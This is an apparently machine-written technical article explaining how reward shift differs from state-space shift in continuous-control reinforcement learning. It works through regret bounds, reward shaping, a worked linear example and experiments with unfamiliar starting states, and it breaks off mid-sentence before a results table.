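# Reward shift and state-space shift in continuous-control reinforcement learning: how they differ and how to test for each

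## What can change between a control policy's training and its use?

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. An algorithm lets the controller act, scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and adjusts the controller to raise later rewards. In continuous control, the actions are real-valued quantities such as motor torques or heater settings, and much of the research uses simulated robots. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next.

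Engineers rarely use a policy under exactly the conditions it was trained in. A reward shift changes the scoring rule, so the same movement in the same situation earns a different reward. A state-space shift keeps the scoring rule and the physics the same but puts the policy in situations that were rare or absent during training. Either shift can lower the average score of a policy that did well in training, and the drop can look the same in both cases.

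### A walker and its decision process

The planar walker, a standard test robot, is a torso on two legs, each with a hip, a knee and an ankle. It moves in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. Its state consists of the joint angles, the height and tilt of the torso, and the velocities of all these parts. An action is a set of torques at the joints. The simulator uses the state and the torques to compute the state a fraction of a second later.

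*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists four reward functions for this body. "Stand" rewards straightened legs and an upright torso. "Walk" also rewards a small forward velocity, and "run" a large one. "Flip" rewards spinning the torso after standing. The body, floor and motors are the same for all four.

The usual formal description is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a tuple $(S, A, R, T, p)$. $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of that next state, and $p(s_0)$ is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The walker's state must therefore include velocities,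 because the same pose can occur in a stride or a fall.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return over an episode is the discounted sum of rewards,

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away keeps a little over a third of its value. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

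One more quantity does a good deal of work later on: how often a policy visits each state. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the successor measure, which adds up the discounted probabilities that the robot is in some region $X$ of the state space at each future step:

$$M^{\pi}(s,a,X) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t \in X \mid s_0=s, a_0=a, \pi).$$

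Averaging this over the starting states and the policy's own first actions, then multiplying by $1-\gamma$ so that the total is one, gives the policy's state distribution. Two policies can have very different state distributions even with the same robot and floor: a walking policy spends nearly all of its time in upright poses in mid-stride, while a flipping policy spends much of its time upside down.

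### Five places where a change can enter

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a single step of interaction. The robot is in state $s$, receives an observation $o$, takes action $a$, arrives in state $s'$ and collects reward $r$. The chain rule of probability, simplified, splits the joint distribution of these five variables into five factors:

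$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s').$$

The simplification assumes that, given the state and action, the sensor readings don't affect the next state, and that, given the next state as well, they don't affect the reward. Each of the five factors has its own generating rule, and any one rule can change while the other four stay the same.

| Part of the step | Factor | A change to the walker |
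|---|---|---|
| Initial state | $p(s_0)$ | Episodes begin with the walker on its back instead of on its feet |
| Observation | $p(o \mid s)$ | A knee sensor reads five degrees too high |
| Policy implementation | $p(a \mid s,o)$ | A cheaper onboard chip runs the same network at lower numerical precision |
| Dynamics | $p(s' \mid s,a)$ | The torso is heavier, or the floor more slippery |
| Reward | $p(r \mid s,a,s')$ | The score pays for backward speed instead of forward speed |

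In the third row, the trained parameters stay the same, but the hardware or software that executes them changes. Random noise added to a torque after the policy has chosen it is a dynamics shift instead, as is a worn motor, because $a$ stands for the action as the policy issued it.

Changes also differ in when they happen. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish a change between training and evaluation from a change during ongoing interaction, and allow for both at once. A zero-shot test involves the first kind because the policy gets no further training under the new condition.

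The first factor, $p(s_0)$, applies only at the reset that begins an episode, when the simulator draws the initial state from it. Every later state is the $s'$ of the previous step, which the policy and the dynamics produce together. Wibowo and colleagues therefore count only a change in the initial-state distribution as a state shift, and treat any later difference in visited states as a consequence of something else. If a heavier torso makes the walker stumble into crouches it never met in training, they record a dynamics shift. If further learning takes the policy into new states, they record no shift, because they define a shift as a difference between two conditions with the policy parameters held fixed. They also record no shift when a policy trained on a fixed dataset later visits states missing from the data. They call this a coverage gap and leave its treatment to future work.

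This classification is useful to an experimenter, who knows which rule she changed and can label the result by it. It is harder to apply from data alone, as an example from the same paper shows. A robot starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Then the starting probability drops to 0.3 and the camera becomes mirrored. The robot still observes "left" with probability 0.7, so its first observations can't reveal that two of the five rules have changed. The change can be detected only when the robot moves and its movements appear reversed.

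### Unfamiliar states, however the robot reached them

Restricting state-space shift to initial states is too narrow for predicting what a policy will do. Suppose the walker has only trained upright and is now lying on its back. The episode may have started that way, or it may have run ten times longer than those in training, so that small errors added up to a fall. In both cases the network receives the same joint angles and velocities and returns the same torques, which were never tested in that position during training.

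From here on, state-space shift will therefore have the wider meaning that the policy must act in states that were rare or absent in its training, while the reward rule and the physics stay the same. An initial-state shift is the simplest way to cause this, because the experimenter just picks the starting pose. A policy that reacts only to its current input responds to a state in the same way whether a reset or a fall led to it. A policy with memory might respond differently, because it retains some information about how it got to the floor.

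"Rare or absent" is a matter of degree. In a continuous state space, almost no state recurs exactly, so "absent" means that training contained nothing close by, and how close is close enough depends on the network. Coverage is the general term for how well the training data include the states and actions that a test requires.

State-space shift does not include changes in the physics, even though these also push a robot into unusual positions. On a slippery floor, torques that produced a step in training may produce a slide, so the policy's actions can be wrong even in poses that were common in training. This is called dynamics shift. Observation shift is also separate, because the state may be ordinary and only its appearance has changed.

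A change in reward can also introduce unfamiliar states. If a walking robot is scored by the flip reward, any behaviour that earns a high score passes through upside-down poses that a walking policy hardly visits. A state-space shift caused by a new reward in this way is called an induced state shift. This overlap is the main reason experiments on reward shift and state-space shift are hard to interpret. It arises because the wider definition of state-space shift describes a difficulty without specifying its cause. A report of a state-space shift should therefore include what the experimenter changed to produce it.

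### How other authors use the words

Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) use nearly the same terms, "state shifts" and "reward shifts", in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, where people help to repair a failing robot policy. The policy trains on one set of initial states with reward $R$, then meets other initial states and a user who wants $R'$. Their reward shift is close to the one defined above. For example, a robot is trained to fetch apples, but its user would accept any fruit. Their state shift is narrower because it concerns only the start of the episode, but broader because it includes an object that turns from red to orange and a cat that wanders into the scene. Their policies work from camera images, so a new colour and a new position both reach the network as changed pixels.

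There is little agreement on how to classify these changes, as colour shows. Wibowo and colleagues also assign a fixed new colour to the initial state, because the scene's appearance is set at reset, but they put lights that move during an episode under dynamics and a displaced camera under observation. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing robustness, puts camera, lighting and colour together under observation. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues separate visual variation, which alters the observation function, from state-space variation, which alters the initial-state distribution "and hence implicitly the state space". These distinctions don't matter for a robot that reads its own joint angles and has no camera, which is one reason to begin with the walker.

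"Reward shift" has no settled meaning either. In *RobustRLlib*, it means feedback that is a noisy or biased version of the intended score, whereas Peng and colleagues use it to mean a change in what the policy is meant to do. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) groups test environments by whether they have different reward functions, transition functions, goals or tasks, or states, so it treats a new goal separately from a new reward function.

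A change in target speed is the hardest case to classify. One study in Wibowo and colleagues' classification tests HalfCheetah, another planar runner, at target velocities outside the training range. The study also tests larger navigation areas and altered masses and friction. Wibowo and colleagues list all of it under initial state and dynamics, not reward. This makes sense if the target speed is a variable drawn at reset and kept in the state, because the rule that gives more reward the closer the speed is to the target then stays the same, and only the variable's starting value changes.

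### Contexts

Kirk and colleagues make both readings precise with a contextual Markov decision process, a family of MDPs indexed by a context $c$ that stays constant within an episode but can differ between episodes. For the walker, $c$ might consist of torso mass and target speed. The context can affect everything except the set of actions, including the reward, the dynamics, the starting states and the observations. Fixing $c$ gives one ordinary MDP.

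When the tasks in a family differ by a context $c$, such as a target speed, the full state is the pair $(s, c)$, where $s$ is the underlying physical state. The family can be described as having one reward function $R(s,c)$, with each target speed a value of $c$, or as having a separate reward function $R_c(s)$ for each target speed. Both descriptions are correct, but the second is more useful for telling reward shift from state-space shift, so "state" here will refer only to the robot and its physical surroundings. A reward shift has occurred if the same state, action and next state earn a different reward. A new target speed is therefore a reward shift. Moving a ball that the robot has to touch is not, if the robot is still rewarded for closeness to the ball, because the ball's position is part of the state.

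A test is in-distribution if its contexts come from the same distribution as the training contexts, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Kirk and colleagues divide tests more finely. In their example, either friction or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 during training while the other stays at 1. Testing at friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation. Setting both to 0.5 combines values that appeared only separately in training, and testing at friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is extrapolation.

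These labels describe contexts, not states. A target speed slightly above the training range is an out-of-distribution context, but the walker may reach it by taking slightly longer strides, without entering any unfamiliar pose. The walker can also end up in an unfamiliar state, such as lying on its back, when the context is familiar.

The designer also chooses whether the policy can observe the context. If the target speed changes and nothing in the input reveals it, no single policy can be optimal at both speeds. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the Principle of Unchanged Optimality, which requires an environment meant for testing generalisation to supply enough information for one policy to be optimal in every context. This is usually easy when the starting pose changes, since the robot can sense its own pose, but when the reward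 changes, the designer has to decide how to represent the new objective in the policy's input.

A common summary of such a test is the generalisation gap, the expected return over the training contexts minus the expected return over the test contexts. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random may have a gap of zero, and that the size of the gap may be uninformative if the training and test reward functions are not comparable. The second weakness is central to reward shift, because the two returns can be in different units.

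### Are tests with changed rewards still scarce?

Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 environments for zero-shot testing. The state varies in 42 of them, the observation in 29, the reward in 20 and the dynamics in 19. Ten vary only the observation, nine only the state and one only the dynamics. None varies only the reward, and in their conclusion they describe reward variation as "very under-studied". This is partly because objects are easy to rearrange or recolour, while changing the reward requires deciding how to inform the policy.

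The 20 environments with changing rewards are also less helpful than one might expect from their number, because Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks, varies the state along with the reward. If an arm trained on doors has to open a drawer, both the reward and the object are new, so when it fails, it is impossible to tell which change caused the failure.

For continuous control, the scarcity has since eased considerably, mostly because of zero-shot reinforcement learning, which trains an agent without any task reward and then requires it to produce a good policy for whatever reward function the tester supplies. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) uses a now-common protocol of pretraining on fixed exploratory data from the walker, a cheetah, a quadruped and a point mass, then testing on 16 tasks across the four. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral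 Foundation Models* (2026) lists generalisation to unseen reward functions as its first experimental question. Each of these robots keeps the same physics across its tasks.

*Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark suite for controlling heating and cooling in simulated buildings, has a "goal adaptation" setting in which only the reward function changes, while the building and the control interface stay the same. For example, the reward may or may not include a penalty for energy use. The suite has separate settings for changes in dynamics and in the available actuators.

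Kirk and colleagues' call for reward variation beyond simple goals, such as a target state, has been only partly met. *TD-JEPA* (2025) adds nine domains to the usual locomotion tests, but they come from OGBench, a newer suite that consists entirely of goal-reaching tasks. Research on robustness, as opposed to zero-shot reinforcement learning, also seems slow to take up changed rewards. Of the eleven studies that Wibowo and colleagues map onto their five parts, only one changes the reward, and it also changes the transition probabilities. They chose those studies as illustrations and do not claim to have done a systematic review, so the count is only weak evidence.

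## Why does a changed reward cause a different failure from unfamiliar states?

If the reward changes after a walker has learned to walk forwards, the torques it learned for an ordinary upright pose may no longer be the best ones. If the reward stays the same but the walker starts on its back, the best torques for every pose are unchanged, but the policy never learned the ones for lying down. Two short derivations make this difference exact.

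### The same behaviour with a different score

Suppose training has finished, the policy $\pi$ is fixed, and its input contains no information about the reward. Now replace the reward function $R$ with $R'$. The policy still receives the same observations and returns the same torques, and the physics still produces the same next states. Every trajectory is exactly as likely as before, and only the score attached to it differs. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return of $\pi$ under $R$. Subtracting the old return from the new one, term by term, gives

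$$J_{R'}(\pi) - J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(R'-R\big)(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[R'-R\big].$$

Here $d^\pi$ is the policy's state distribution, extended to include the action taken in each state and the state that follows. The second step groups the terms by transition instead of by time. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the sum of the weights $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a new reward that averages 0.1 less per step lowers the return by 10.

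An engineer can compute this change by rescoring old episodes with the new reward, without running the robot again. The identity assumes that the policy has no access to the reward. Kirk and colleagues allow policies that take in the whole history of an episode, including past rewards, and such a policy could start to behave differently after a few steps.

Regret is the gap between the policy's return and that of the best policy for the new reward, so it can differ from the change in return. If the new reward is 0.1 lower everywhere, an optimal policy's return drops by 10, but its regret stays at zero.

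To bound the regret, let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the two rewards on any transition. By the identity above, no fixed policy's return can change by more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be optimal for $R$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ optimal for $R'$. The regret of the old policy under the new reward splits into three brackets:

$$J_{R'}(\pi_{\text{new}})-J_{R'}(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \big[J_{R'}(\pi_{\text{new}})-J_R(\pi_{\text{new}})\big]+\big[J_R(\pi_{\text{new}})-J_R(\pi_{\text{old}})\big]+\big[J_R(\pi_{\text{old}})-J_{R'}(\pi_{\text{old}})\big].$$

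The middle bracket is zero or negative because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the best policy under the old reward. The other two are each at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the regret is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (2022) states this bound for using one task's optimal policy on another task. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a related bound for successor features, a method that reuses several earlier policies. In that bound, the loss depends on how far the new reward is from the earlier ones.

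The bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no return can exceed 100, and the bound reaches 100 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. It is still useful for small changes, and it does not depend on the physics or the number of states.

### The same task in states that training missed

If only the starting states change, and the reward and physics stay fixed, the same policy can remain optimal. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) relies on a theorem that Bellman and Dreyfus published in 1959. It shows that in a discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions, a single policy achieves the highest possible return from every starting state. Because of the Markov property, the best action in a state does not depend on how the episode began. The policy has to observe the full state, and continuous states and actions require extra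 technical conditions.

The right torques for a walker on its back were therefore the same during training as they are in the test, but training did not reinforce them. Two networks that output the same torques in every upright pose earn the same training return, even if one outputs better torques when the walker is lying down.

The optimal action in each state doesn't depend on where episodes start, but a small network may be unable to represent the optimal policy. It then has to trade accuracy in some states for accuracy in others, and the best compromise depends on where episodes start.

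How much does a wrong action cost? Let $V^*(s)$ be the best achievable return from state $s$. Define the action error as the return lost by taking action $a$ once and acting optimally from then on:

$$\Delta(s,a) = V^*(s) - \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big].$$

It is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. Now add up $\gamma^t\Delta(s_t,a_t)$ along the trajectories of some policy $\pi$. The term $-\gamma V^*(s_{t+1})$ from each step cancels the term $V^*(s_{t+1})$ from the next, so only $V^*(s_0)$ minus the policy's own return is left:

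$$V^*(s_0)-V^\pi(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi_{s_0},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\Delta(s,a)\big].$$

This is a case of the performance difference lemma, which Agarwal and colleagues credit to Kakade and Langford (2002). Regret is the accumulated action error, averaged over the states the policy visits in the test when it starts from $s_0$.

Training reduces the average error over the states visited in training. Let $C$ be the largest ratio of how often the test visits a state to how often training visited it. The average error in the test is then at most $C$ times the average error in training. For example, if the test visits no pose more than five times as often as training did, its average error is at most five times the training error. But if the test visits a pose that training never reached, $C$ is infinite and the inequality puts no limit on the test error, even when the training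 error is zero.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, work out the consequences for policies that learn by copying an expert. Suppose an episode lasts $T$ steps with a cost between 0 and 1 at each, the copy chooses a wrong action in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the expert's states, and one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost. The copy's extra cost is then at most the smaller of $TCu\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$. With 1,000 steps, an error rate of 0.1%, $u = 1$ and $C = 5$, this bound is 5. If $C$ is infinite, only the second term is left, and the bound is 1,000, the highest cost any policy could incur. Both bounds apply only if the copy starts where the expert started.

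The main example is a car that reaches unfamiliar states through its own mistakes. In the expert's data, braking at one moment almost perfectly predicts braking at the next, so the network learns to rely on its previous action. One mistaken touch of the brake then makes another more likely, and the car ends up stopped where the expert never stopped.

Spencer and colleagues also give a reason not to treat these bounds as predictions. When the network can represent the expert and has plenty of data, its error rate can fall to nearly zero, and they found that plain copying did very well on the benchmarks then in common use. An infinite $C$ removes the guarantee, but the network may still happen to generalise correctly.

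Broad training restores some of the guarantee. Agarwal and colleagues use one distribution of starting states for training and another for evaluation. They show that a policy that training can barely improve further is also nearly optimal from the evaluation starts, as long as its training visits cover the states an optimal policy would pass through from those starts. This supports training the walker from many poses even if only one matters in the end. The result applies to policies that store separate action probabilities for each state, so it does not carry over directly to neural networks.

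### An example small enough to solve

We can calculate both failures for a point that moves along a line. Its position is $x$, and each action $u$ moves it to $x + u$. Each step adds a penalty of $x^2 + u^2$, which grows with the point's distance from zero and the size of its move. The aim is to minimize the total penalty, without discounting.

If a step costs $x^2 + wu^2$, where $w$ is the weight on effort, and the lowest total cost from position $x$ is $Px^2$, then the best action minimises $x^2 + wu^2 + P(x+u)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $u = -\frac{P}{w+P}x$, and substituting this back gives $P^2 = P + w$. For $w = 1$, $P$ is 1.618 and the optimal rule is $u = -0.618x$, so each step covers about 62% of the remaining distance.

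If the effort weight rises to 10 and the policy receives no signal of the change, the old rule moves the point exactly as before. The cost of each step is now $(1 + 10\times 0.382)x^2 = 4.82x^2$, and the squared positions add up to $1.17x_0^2$, so the total cost from a starting position $x_0$ is $5.64x_0^2$. The best rule for the new cost, $u = -0.270x$, moves the point more slowly and has a total cost of $3.70x_0^2$. The old rule's total is therefore 52% higher than necessary. Its action is wrong at every position except zero, including the positions most common in training.

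The example of the second failure uses the original cost. Suppose the policy trained only on positions within 1 of zero and learned the optimal rule perfectly there, but its action stays constant outside that range, so it moves by $-0.618$ at any position above 1. Starting at 10, it needs 15 steps to return to the familiar range, and its total cost is about 596, compared with an optimal cost of 162.

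The performance difference lemma accounts for the whole gap. In this example, the action error is exactly $(|x|-1)^2$ outside the training range and zero inside it, so no test inside that range could have revealed the problem. The error is 81 at the first step and about 70 at the second, and it adds up to 435 over the 15 steps, which is the difference between 596.4 and 161.8. This result assumes that the policy's output stays flat outside the training range. A policy that continued in a straight line would have been optimal from any starting position.

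Moving the target is worse than either of the previous cases. Suppose the cost becomes $(x-1)^2 + u^2$, so the point should now sit at 1, and the point starts at 0. The old rule leaves it there and incurs a cost of 1 at every step, so its total cost grows without limit. The best rule has a total cost of 1.618. Training covered every position between 0 and 1, so unfamiliar states did not cause this loss.

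However, the length of a failure does not reliably identify its cause. The point that started at 10 stopped accumulating loss once it returned to familiar states, while the moved target added loss at every step. But raising the effort weight, which also changes the reward, produced a finite loss, and a walker that never learned to stand up can lie on its back indefinitely under an unchanged reward.

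### Reward changes that leave the best policy alone

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies two ways to change a reward without changing which policy is optimal. One is to multiply every reward by the same positive number, which multiplies every return by that number and so keeps the returns in the same order.

The other is potential-based shaping. Choose any bounded function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each transition. Along a trajectory these additions cancel in pairs, just as the values did in the performance difference lemma, and what remains is

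$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

This amount depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is a special case, with $\Phi = c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state.

Such changes can greatly alter the return. In the example on the line, adding five times the change in squared position, $5(x_{t+1}^2 - x_t^2)$, to the cost of each step lowers the total cost by 500 for every rule that brings the point from 10 to zero. The optimal cost goes from 162 to $-338$, but the optimal rule is still $u = -0.618x$. Someone who monitored only the total cost would see a large change even though the rule needed no correction.

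Other additions can change the best behaviour. When Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) taught a simulated agent to ride a bicycle, they gave it extra reward for progress towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop to collect that reward repeatedly. A potential-based reward would have prevented this, because moving away from the goal would have subtracted the reward gained by moving towards it.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any transformation outside these two kinds may make the old policy suboptimal unless one assumes more about the environment. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, points out that their proof requires a condition on the transition dynamics, which later work has weakened. Within a single environment, more changes are harmless, such as lowering the reward for an action that was already a poor choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability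 in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by characterising all transformations that preserve optimal policies.

The bound $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ does not account for this, since doubling a reward makes $\varepsilon$ large but leaves the regret at zero. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) propose a distance that does. They first convert both rewards to a standard form that removes any shaping, then base the distance on the correlation between them over a chosen set of transitions, which removes differences in scale. The distance ranges from 0, for rewards that differ only in shaping or scale, to 1. They prove that the regret is at most a constant times this distance, divided by $1-\gamma$, if the chosen transitions cover those that the optimal policies for both rewards would produce.

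A large distance between two reward functions does not imply a large regret. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that jumps to a random state whatever the agent does. Every policy has the same expected return in that environment, so changing the reward cannot cause any regret.

They also describe a case where a difference in reward has no effect until the environment changes. A user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, while the agent's reward ranks them A, C, B. At first the agent goes to A, which is also the user's first choice. When A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least. By the definition used here, this is a reward shift that was present from the beginning. An engineer who looked only at when the failure began would blame the change in the environment.

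### When a new reward leads to new states

Suppose the walker was trained to run forwards but is now rewarded for running backwards. A policy that receives no information about the change keeps running forwards with the same strides. Its return falls by the amount given in the identity, even though it visits no unfamiliar states.

A new reward changes which states the walker visits only if something uses that reward to change its behaviour, such as a policy that takes a description of the reward as an input or an algorithm that computes a new policy from the old data. To score well, the walker must then lean and push the other way and move backwards, which a forward runner almost never does, so the training data contain few or no examples of what the torques do in those states. Because of this induced state shift, a policy can fail at running backwards either because it maps the new reward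 to the wrong behaviour or because it attempts the right behaviour but lacks the skill to carry it out.

The derivation of the regret bound shows the same problem. The last of the three brackets averages the reward difference over the states that the old policy visits, which old logs contain. The first bracket averages it over the states that the new optimal policy would visit, which the logs may lack entirely. Gleave and colleagues need their transitions to cover both optimal policies for the same reason.

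Only some new rewards lead the policy into unfamiliar states. In the example on the line, raising the effort weight leads to no new positions, because the slower rule moves the point through the same stretch more gradually. Moving the target to 10 does lead to new positions if the policy was trained within 1 of zero. An experimenter can therefore limit the problem by choosing new rewards whose best policies stay within the states covered by the old data.

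Wibowo and colleagues count only a change at the reset as a state shift, so they would classify the backward run solely as a change in the reward mechanism. That classification doesn't identify the remedy, because the policy needs training on more reward functions if it misinterpreted the reward, but data from backward motion if it lacks the skill.

Theoretical bounds can hide the same distinction. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) bounds the loss on a new task by the sum of four terms: the distance between the rewards, the distance between the dynamics, an error from combining policies across different dynamics, and the approximation error of the learned quantities. The bound has no separate term for state coverage. The effect of missing states would presumably be included in the approximation error, along with every other cause of inaccurate learning.

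### Is the distinction only a matter of notation?

One can object that this distinction depends on what counts as part of the state. The contextual MDP of Kirk and colleagues includes the context, and with it any description of the reward, in the full state. The initial-state distribution is then $p(c)\,p(s \mid c)$, the probability of the context times the probability of the physical state given that context. A new reward is a new value of $c$ drawn at the reset, so every reward shift within such a family is formally an initial-state shift. The theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus also applies to this enlarged state, so one policy is optimal for every combination of pose and reward, and the correct action in a given enlarged state does not change either.

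This objection is mathematically correct, and it holds in the example on the line if the policy receives its distance from the target, $x - g$, instead of its position. If the target moves to 1 and the policy starts at 0, the input is $-1$, which is within the familiar range, and the policy acts optimally. If the target moves to 10, the input is $-10$. This is the mirror image of starting at 10 with the target at zero, and the cost is again 596 against 162, so the reward shift has become a state-space shift in every respect.

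But this works only because someone has supplied the target and encoded it in a way that fits what the policy already learned. Suppose instead that the network receives the target $g$ as a separate input, which was zero throughout training. The first-layer weights on that input get no gradient, so they typically keep their random initial values. When $g$ becomes 1, those weights shift the action in an arbitrary direction. This network may then do anything, even though the other one performs perfectly under the same new reward.

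Once a description of the reward is part of the input, the experiment measures how well the policy generalises over that input. The coverage argument applies here too, so the training rewards have to include something close to the test reward. Whether the walker can get up off the floor is a separate question, because practice in more poses does not teach a policy how its actions should vary with the reward description if that description never varied during training.

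An unannounced change, by contrast, cannot be learned in advance under any choice of notation. Suppose the target on the line will be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input doesn't reveal which. The average of $(x-1)^2$ and $(x+1)^2$ is $x^2 + 1$, so the best rule without this information is the old one, $u = -0.618x$. Starting from zero, a policy that follows this rule stays there and incurs a penalty of 1 at every step, whichever target is the real one. A policy given the target as input would incur a total penalty of 1.618. Neither better training nor more training data would reduce the first policy's penalty, because the input is the same in both cases and the right actions are opposite.

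A policy with memory could recover if it received its costs as it acted. To tell the two targets apart, it would first have to move away from zero, where both give a cost of exactly 1. But this would be learning during the test, and it requires a cost signal that many deployed robots don't have.

Peng and colleagues study this problem in household robots that serve human users. In one of their tasks, the robot has to go to a goal object whose colour is new. The colour is irrelevant if the user wants the robot to go to any goal, but it determines which object is correct if the user wants the yellow one. The scene may be identical in both cases, so the robot can't tell from its camera image what the user wants. The user provides this information by demonstrating the task once and then confirming which features of the scene don't matter.

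## How well do controllers act in states they did not train on?

The most direct test is to train a policy from one range of starting states and then run it from a wider range, with the same reward and physics. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) did this in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, using Thrower, a simulated robot arm that has to throw a ball into a box. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update.

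### Wider starting positions

At each reset, the simulator uses a random seed to draw the starting state from a fixed range and to place the box. A policy trained on a single seed therefore begins every episode in the same scene. After training, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the starting state by up to 100 and averaged the return over 100 test seeds. Returns on this task are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

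| Training seeds | Original starts | 5 times wider | 10 times | 20 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −95.5 | −97.2 | −101.1 | −110.3 |
| 2 | −74.6 | −77.9 | −78.4 | −78.4 | −84.8 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −53.6 | −54.7 | −53.9 | −64.5 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −53.7 | −54.1 | −56.7 | −70.7 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −49.2 | −51.4 | −50.3 | −58.9 |

For the policy trained on 100 seeds, widening the starting range by up to 20 times made almost no difference, and widening it 100 times lowered the score by only about 9 points. The number of training seeds mattered far more. With the original starting range, the policy trained on one seed scored 51 points lower than the policy trained on 100. This is also a failure in unfamiliar states, because the policy trained in one scene and was tested in 100 new ones. Training on five seeds removed most of this loss.

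Differences of a few points probably mean little. The one-seed policy scored better with starts five times wider than with the original starts, which is hard to explain except by chance. A factor of 100 may also be less extreme than it sounds, because a joint angle that originally varied by a hundredth of a radian would now vary by one radian. These returns also don't measure regret. A throw from an awkward position may be harder for any policy, so some of the 9 points may be unavoidable. Finding out how many would require a reference policy trained on the wide range.

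To see why a few more seeds help so much, Zhang and colleagues tested whether policies memorise their training scenes. They divided the state space into three regions and, in randomly chosen regions, multiplied the reward by a random number between −1 and 1 that varied with the starting state. PPO easily learned to collect this random reward with one training seed, but with 100 seeds it mostly learned the true reward, presumably because it had too many arbitrary patterns to memorise.

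The number of training seeds needed depends on the task. When the Thrower scene contained five boxes, and an index in the input showed which of them earned a reward, even policies trained on 100 seeds did worse on the test seeds. This version varies the reward and the scene together, because the index describes the reward. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks to predict the next state and reward, since others had claimed that such models make policies more robust, but the policies became less robust. On Reacher, a two-link arm that moves its tip to a target, ordinary PPO had generalised well, but the predictive version did worse on test seeds than on training seeds. The gap between training and test performance also grew on Thrower.

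### Visited, reachable and unreachable states

The multiplier measures how far a starting state is from the usual ones, but not whether the robot could have got there by itself. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of state: on-policy states, which the trained policy visits; off-policy states, which are reachable but which the policy doesn't visit; and unreachable states. For a walker that always starts on its feet, mid-stride poses are on-policy. Lying on its back is off-policy, because a bad enough sequence of torques would put it there. Hanging three metres above the floor is unreachable, because the walker can't jump that high.

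An algorithm that explores sometimes reaches off-policy states, so the training data may contain a few of them, especially from early in training, when the robot falls a lot. The data never contain unreachable states, so the coverage argument gives no guarantee for them, and success there depends entirely on how the network generalises.

Witty and colleagues tested deep Q-networks, which choose from a fixed list of actions, on a common benchmark task. The networks made poor decisions even in states only slightly different from those the policy visits, although the researchers had not picked those states to cause failures. This looks worse than the Thrower result, but the experiments differ in task, algorithm and type of action, and they have no common scale for comparing "slightly different" with "20 times wider".

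### Moving the whole room

A robot can also enter a new place where everything works as before. Mesbah and Wu (2026) created this situation in *Before We Adapt* using FourRooms, a grid world with rooms 13 cells wide. They tested two methods that learn a model to predict the result of each action. Dyna-Q trains on the model's predictions as if they were real experience. TD-MPC compresses each observation into an internal code, predicts how the code will change, and plans a few steps ahead.

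They trained each model in one room for 100,000 steps, repeated this with six random seeds, and then froze the models. In the cleanest test, they moved the room by 26 or 39 cells along one axis and kept its layout, its obstacles, the effects of the actions and the reward rule. They compared the prediction error $E_c$ in the moved room with the average error in the training room:

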